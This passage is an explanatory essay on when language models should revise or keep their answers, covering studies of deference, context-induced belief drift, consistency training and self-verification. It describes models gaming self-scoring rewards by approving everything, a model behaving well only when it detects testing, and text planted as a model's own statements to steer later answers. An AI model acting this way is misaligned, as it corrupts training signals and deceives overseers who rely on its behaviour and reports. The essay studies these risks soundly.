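The geography experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would. Agolli cites it because Gemma's confidence predicted which answers it kept, but this was clear only when the contrary advice was weak. When the advice's stated accuracy was above 70%, Gemma changed nearly all of its hidden answers, so its confidence had little influence. Agolli's example uses warnings that are right 90% of the time, so the argument relies on confidence in the range where it seemed to stop mattering. However, the experiment tested one small model, and the advice was about the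 answer, not the reasoning.

Hu, in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), offers more direct counter-evidence. Open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions, were shown that a group of other models disagreed, and answered again. A revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so blocking only the harmful revisions requires identifying which first answers were right. Across six model families, the best available signals ranked a right answer above a wrong one 64–89% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure didn't keep rising with size in Qwen2.5 models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. One model's stated reasons for its revisions did not help distinguish the harmful ones from the beneficial ones.

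By the same measure, the signal in Agolli's example would score 95%. An agent with a weaker signal could still do better than always deferring if it kept only the conclusions with the strongest signal, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the signal weakens. Suppose the signal's strength follows one bell curve for sound conclusions and another of the same width for unsound ones, and the agent chooses the best possible cut-off. With a signal that scores 89%, the agent would earn about 20 points instead of 50. At 72%, which is about Hu's average, it would earn 0.3. Always deferring earns 0, so a developer would gain almost nothing by letting an agent with such a signal overrule the warnings.

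Hu also tried to make models more selective about which answers they revised by shifting their internal states along a direction associated with correct answers. This changed how often they revised, but within the practical range, harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together. Even without the shift, Qwen2.5-3B revised 96% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones, so it was hardly using any signal that distinguished them. The intervention alone doesn't prove that no such signal existed, because it pushed every case in the same direction and so gave the model no information about which answers were right.

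These were fairly small models facing social pressure, often with no argument to assess, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. Sonnet 4.6's behavior on the arithmetic task suggests that No Discrimination is false for some models, since it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. But it did this mostly by recalculating, and the user's line was not a warning with a known track record. Recalculating gives a model new evidence, which it can also use in its self-assessment. This is a good reason to reject an automatic veto, but it doesn't require a hidden signal.

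Hu similarly concludes that it is better to add information before the model revises its answer than to filter its revisions afterwards. When the other models were unanimous and wrong, harmful revisions were about 2.2 times as common as when the group was divided. An application should therefore avoid presenting several copies of one opinion as a consensus. It can also give the model a way to test the disputed claim.

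In the vulnerability case, the agent could build a harmless version of the attack and run it on an isolated machine. If the forbidden command runs, the function is vulnerable, regardless of the evaluator's track record. If it doesn't run, the agent may have built the test badly, so it should report the vulnerability as unconfirmed and say what it tried.

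## Is consistency within a context a virtue or a vulnerability?

Users can talk a model out of a right answer, but a model's views can also change when nobody objects, for example while it reads a long document. If many of these changes happen for no good reason, that is an argument for making models more consistent. But a consistent model keeps its mistakes, and whoever shaped its early answers has more influence over its later ones.

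### Changing position after a debate or a book

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it something else to do, and then asked the question again with all the intervening text in its context. They recorded its stated belief by having it choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. They recorded its behavior by giving it a task in which each available action implied a position, and having another model judge which position it had acted on.

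Between their first and second answers, some models spent ten rounds debating another model or listening to it try to persuade them. These conversations were about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. In other runs, the models read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing, or researched the same subjects online. The questions in those runs came from political surveys on issues such as gun control and abortion. The table shows how often the second answer differed from the first.

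| Model | Stated belief, after debate | Behavior, after debate | Stated belief, after reading | Behavior, after reading | Stated belief, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

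GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated beliefs when another model tried to persuade it with facts. GPT-5 is from 2025, and newer models may change theirs less often.

Some of these changes were reasonable, because a debate supplies arguments and Geng and colleagues chose debatable safety requests, which one model accepted and another refused. The rates also include changes that would have happened by chance. Chance can't explain much of the change in GPT-5's stated political beliefs after reading, because only 1.7% of those beliefs changed after research. But its behavior changed about as often after research (9.9%) as after reading (10.1%), so the reading may have had little effect on its behavior.

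The best evidence of change without good reason comes from an experiment with redacted texts. For each survey question, Geng and colleagues blacked out the sentences in a text that were closest to it in meaning. Grok 4 had changed 90% of its answers when given a set of complete conservative texts, and it still changed 90% when the 200 closest sentences were missing from each text. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its specific content on the topic.

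That conclusion is too strong for Grok 4, because the ten closest sentences alone changed 77% of its answers, and the closest fifty changed 90%. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a search for similar sentences can also miss relevant arguments. For example, a chapter in favour of limited government is relevant to gun control even if it never mentions guns.

A model that never changed its mind would score perfectly on a measure that only counts changes. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for opinion drift, therefore also tests whether models can distinguish updates that the evidence supports from drift caused by conversational pressure.

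### What people lose when answers change

Even when an agent revises its judgment for the better, the change can cause trouble, because people make plans based on what it told them earlier. Suppose an agent says a migration will take four hours, and an engineer books Saturday night for it. If the agent later expects nine hours and carries on without telling the engineer, the engineer will still be planning for four.

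An agent also needs to keep its assumptions stable during a long task. Suppose it assumes that the new servers keep time in UTC, writes ten scripts on that basis, and then switches to local time for the next ten. Even if local time is correct, the project now contains two conventions, which might be harder to repair than the same mistake in all twenty scripts.

A stable system is also easier to check. A developer who had tested Grok 4's political answers in an empty context would have wrongly predicted more than a quarter of the answers it gave after reading at length. Mancoridis and Hitzig make a similar point about systems in which a model reviews its own work. If the model's idea of a bug differs between writing code and reviewing it, a warning may reflect that difference instead of a defect in the code.

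### Training on groups of answers

Developers usually train a model by scoring each response separately. Pres and colleagues argue that this misses failures that only show up when one compares responses. Suppose one user asks, "MSG is safe, right?" and another asks, "MSG is harmful, right?" A model that says yes to both may get a good score each time. Pres and colleagues therefore propose to score groups of answers with a consistency function φ, which might be 0 if two answers agree and −1 if they don't. One way to use it is to choose the model's weights θ to maximise

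$$L(\theta) + \lambda\, E\left[\varphi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\right]$$

Here *L* is the ordinary training objective, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are related inputs, *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> are the model's answers, and λ is the weight given to consistency.

Consistent answers don't always have to be the same. If a model learns that a claim is true, it should reject claims that contradict it. Pres and colleagues also want a model's descriptions of itself to match its behavior, so a model that says it would refuse a certain request should refuse it.

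Many of these relations can be checked without knowing the right answer, which makes the proposal easy to apply but also limits it. A model that tells everyone MSG is harmful gets the same consistency score as one that tells everyone it is safe. So does a model that avoids contradiction by never saying anything definite. Pres and colleagues expect this problem and suggest combining consistency with ordinary rewards for helpful and specific answers.

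When training rewards both accuracy and consistency, their relative weight matters. Suppose a model earns 1 point for each right answer and loses λ points if its answers to two versions of a question disagree. It scores 1 − λ if it gets only one version right, and 0 if it gives the same wrong answer to both. When λ is above 1, the model scores higher by giving the same wrong answer twice than by getting one version right.

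Pres and colleagues also say it is an open question whether consistency training could make models too rigid for tasks where the answer should depend on the context. But they argue that in high-stakes work, a model whose explanations reliably matched its behavior might be worth some loss of accuracy, because people could audit it.

A more philosophical objection is that strong pressure to be consistent everywhere could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, including what it tends to do and how people treat it. Such a model might recognize when someone is testing it and consistently behave well only then. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe its behavior faithfully should be easier to oversee, and might even report that it intends to deceive. The strength of this reply depends on how wide a range of situations people use to compare the descriptions with the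 behavior, and a model that behaves differently when nobody is watching could pass every comparison. Pres and colleagues accept that developers would still have to test for deception, and they don't argue that models should be perfectly consistent.

### Training a model to match its own later answers

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) study stability within a single context. They have a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one list, so that it sees its earlier answers each time. Because no new evidence arrives, the model's probabilities shouldn't move in a predictable direction, a condition called the martingale property. In an example with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

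Kim and colleagues train the model to begin where it would otherwise end up. Given the answers so far, let *p*<sup>(*k*)</sup> be the model's prediction for the answer *k* places ahead, averaged over the answers it might give in between. The loss compares a nearer prediction with a more distant one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SC} = E_{k_1 < k_2}\left[H\left(p^{(k_2)},\, p^{(k_1)}\right)\right]$$

*H* is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the nearer prediction equals the more distant one. Each training step keeps the more distant prediction fixed as the target and changes only the nearer one.

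Suppose that after training, any two of these predictions are close, in the sense that their Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) is at most ε. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining violation of the martingale property is then at most a constant times √ε. For the probability of a single answer *a*, their proof gives

$$\left|p^{(k)}(a) - p^{(1)}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

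If ε is 0.02, for example, the expected probability of an answer can't drift by more than 10 percentage points. The theorem assumes that training has brought the predictions this close at every distance, but the actual training covered only the next six answers.

The training greatly reduced drift in both Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. The next table compares the ordinary Llama model, answering once, with the trained model, which was first given five answers that the model had produced in separate runs. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

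| Questions | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, trained | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TinyMMLU) | 61.2% | 62.2% | 0.246 | 0.157 |
| Science (AI2-ARC) | 80.5% | 80.5% | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 78.0% | 77.0% | 0.107 | 0.067 |

Accuracy hardly changed and calibration improved. But when the trained model saw only one earlier answer instead of five, its calibration was worse than the ordinary model's on two of the three sets.

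The view a model settles into isn't necessarily better than its first one. The untrained Llama model's favoured answer was right on 50% of the common-sense questions when it wrote its list without first seeing any separate answers, compared with 78% when it answered once in the ordinary way. Kim and colleagues say their method stabilises both correct and incorrect beliefs.

### More agreement, less accuracy

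A model that has to approve its own answers can become more consistent by writing better answers or by judging them less strictly. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this problem in training where one model both writes responses and scores them. The model can increase its reward without improving its responses by scoring them more generously. In the extreme case, called "always-yes collapse", it approves everything. In one experiment, this kind of training without safeguards lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by about 19 points over 400 steps.

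Rewarding agreement between separate runs has a similar problem. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35%, and another wrong answer 25%. Two runs then agree 34.5% of the time. If training rewards agreement, the most common answer becomes more common, until the runs always agree and the model is always wrong. Developers can add a bonus that keeps its answers varied. But *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes how they rank by frequency. Such a bonus can keep the right answer among the samples, where a separate checker might find it, but can't make that answer the most common.

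Judging its own answers can help a model improve when its verdicts are checked against an outside standard. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model learned to judge its own answers by comparing its verdicts with correctness labels. This training alone also improved its answers. A model can't do well at this task by approving everything, because some of its answers are labeled wrong.

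### The consistency dilemma

A developer choosing between two equally accurate models might prefer the more consistent one. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether that is safe, using 12 kinds of test in which a model produced something and then judged it, for 3,951 results in all. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a soccer pitch as an example of a concept and listed its attributes. When asked later, it denied that the example had all of those attributes.

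Mancoridis and Hitzig found the link between consistency and repeated medical mistakes across 440 pairings of a model with a medical concept, and it remained after they controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, a score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. They call this the consistency dilemma, because the models that seem easiest to build into a larger system may also repeat the most mistakes.

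This pattern holds only between models. A model was not noticeably more likely to repeat mistakes about the concepts it applied most consistently. The ten models can also differ in many ways besides consistency, so the study doesn't show that making a given model more consistent would make it less safe.

One such difference is how readily models say yes. A model counts as consistent in these tests if it confirms that its output has the intended property, so a model that approves almost everything will often look consistent. It may also approve medical advice that leaves out an important warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't separated this tendency from real consistency. The association became much weaker when they left out the test in which a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it, which fits this explanation. Either way, a developer shouldn't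 assume that the more consistent of two models is the more reliable one.

### Influence through early statements

The more weight a model gives to its own earlier statements, the more other people can influence it by shaping those statements. Someone may get the model to take a position before it has seen the relevant evidence, or write text that appears in the context as the model's own. The model's later answer can then depend on a statement it never had good reason to believe. This can also happen by accident, for example when a summariser adds a decision that nobody made.

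*Cached Selves*, a post by Salamon and Rayhawk on the rationality forum LessWrong, describes a similar tendency in people. If you say something without obvious outside pressure, you are likely to believe it afterward, even if you were lying, a salesperson tricked you into saying it, or you said it almost by chance. In an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, people told others that a boring task had been interesting. Those paid $20 for the lie still thought the task was boring, while those paid $1 were more likely to say later that it had been interesting. One explanation is that the people paid $1 remembered calling the task interesting, and the money didn't seem enough to explain why they had said it.

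The later request can even seem unrelated to the first. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had a volunteer ask homeowners to put a large, ugly "Drive Safely" sign in their yards, and 19% agreed. The figure was 76% among people who had accepted a tiny version of the sign two weeks earlier, and nearly half among people who had signed a petition to keep America beautiful. According to a note added to the post in 2021, most studies of priming, a related effect, have probably failed to replicate.

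The closest test with a language model also used writing. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. Its attitude to Putin then shifted toward the essay's position, and shifted much further when the model seemed to have a choice about which essay to write. In that condition, the researchers told GPT that it could write either essay but that a particular one would help them more, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025).

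Critics called these results "context window effects" and disputed that they involved cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their words and beliefs conflict. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics this human pattern, not that it is sentient, and offered new data. The human pattern is itself in doubt. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes an attempt to repeat a 1983 experiment in which students wrote essays in favour of banning alcohol on campus. The replication didn't confirm that people change their attitudes more when they feel free to refuse to write the essay.

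People and models also differ in what they can do about it. Salamon and Rayhawk list some possible strategies, without recommending them. They include ignoring "sunk words" as one would ignore sunk costs, working things out again from the raw data, and taking your equals' opinions as seriously as those of the person you were ten minutes ago, which is close to Christensen's impartiality. All of this is difficult for a person who remembers what they said, whereas an application can leave the essay out of the model's next context. But people usually know which statements they made themselves, while a model may have only the format of the text to go by.

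### Promises and beliefs

Some earlier statements, such as promises, should keep their influence. Suppose the agent told the engineer that it wouldn't touch the customer database before Monday and that the database held 40 gigabytes. On Sunday, the agent finds that the database holds 90. It should correct the figure immediately, since its earlier statement is no reason to believe the old number. It should still wait until Monday, even if it now thinks starting on Sunday would be better, because the engineer may have told customers that the database will be available all weekend.

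The engineer can release the agent from its promise, but no one's permission would justify ignoring the evidence about the size of the database. If the discovery means the agent can't finish on time, it should tell the engineer and ask for a new start date. It shouldn't start early on its own or keep using the smaller figure to make the old plan look achievable.

A training method that only rewards a model for repeating itself treats the promise and the figure alike. The resulting model may keep its promises but also repeat its mistakes. Training it to reconsider everything could lead it to correct its mistakes but break its promises. A commitment also doesn't protect against planted text unless the agent, or someone with the authority to bind it, actually made that commitment. The agent can ask the engineer whether the promise was real, which usually causes less trouble than breaking a real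 promise or following a false one.

### Changing openly

The practical arguments for consistency mostly count against silent changes. In the case of the Saturday migration, the agent can respond to its new estimate in three ways:

- It can repeat that the migration will take four hours, which is consistent but wrong.
- It can use nine hours from now on without mentioning the earlier figure, which is accurate but leaves the engineer with the wrong plan.
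- It can write that the migration will take nine hours instead of four because the database is larger than it had assumed.

With the last response, the engineer can book a longer window and check the size of the database. The same approach works for the time zones. If the agent records that it has switched to local time, it or someone else can correct the first ten scripts.

Geng and colleagues warn that a model's beliefs may change silently as its context grows. But the models they tested answered by choosing between statements, giving a rating or taking an action, so the results don't show how often the models would mention the change in ordinary conversation.

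A model that openly says it has changed its mind may still be wrong. It may have given in to a persistent user, and its stated reason may not be the real one. A reason that someone can check, such as the size of a database, is more useful than "on reflection". Too many announcements would also be a problem, since an engineer who is told about every small change in an estimate will stop reading the announcements. Changes matter most when they affect something people have already done or planned.

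Another strategy on Salamon and Rayhawk's list is to tell people in advance that you often change your mind, so that you feel less pressure to stay consistent. An agent could similarly call its first estimate provisional. The engineer might then wait for a firmer one before booking.

### Which kinds of consistency survive

The strongest candidate is consistency between different presentations of the same evidence. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) calls this canonical-context consistency. Let *c* be a single prompt that contains all the information for a task, and let *h* be a conversation in which the user supplies the same information bit by bit, with the model's replies in between. The probabilities that the model gives to its possible final answers should be about the same:

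$$\pi(y \mid h) \approx \pi(y \mid c)$$

Suppose a user reports that the migration crashed, and the agent guesses that the network failed. The user then adds that the disk was full and that the network logs are clean. If the agent had received all three facts at once, it would have blamed the disk. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* calls the influence of such premature replies self-anchored drift. In-context consistency would require the agent to keep blaming the network, while canonical-context consistency would require it to drop that guess and blame the disk.

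It also addresses the shifts that Geng and colleagues measured, since a model should give the same answer about gun control whether or not its context includes a book with nothing relevant to the topic. It reduces the influence of planted statements too, because a sentence that appears to be the model's own but carries no evidence shouldn't change the final answer. Like Hedden's time-slice view, it makes the answer depend on the total evidence and not on the order in which the agent formed its opinions.

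Giving the same answer to two presentations of the same evidence doesn't make the answer true, since a model can misread the evidence the same way each time. It can also be hard to tell whether two presentations contain the same evidence. If the agent suggested a test and the user ran it, the result belongs in both versions. If an earlier reply records something the agent saw in a file that no longer exists, that reply is evidence too, and leaving it out would make the comparison unfair.

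Inconsistency between an agent's claims is still a useful warning sign. If the agent says that a script contacts no outside server and also that it uploads a log to one, at least one of these statements is false. The contradiction doesn't show which, so an agent that always keeps its earlier statement would sometimes keep the false one. Agreement between a model's answers and its own judgments of them is also worth measuring, but it becomes much less informative once a developer trains the model for that agreement without an outside standard.

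Repeating an earlier claim has little value in itself. An agent that responds well to its evidence will usually repeat itself while the evidence stays the same, and stop when the evidence changes. To find out why an agent still calls the script safe at step 53, a developer can start fresh runs with the same script and bug report but without the earlier verdict. If the fresh runs also usually call the script safe, the agent's consistency is probably harmless. If they usually call it harmful, the earlier verdict is probably keeping the agent from changing its answer.
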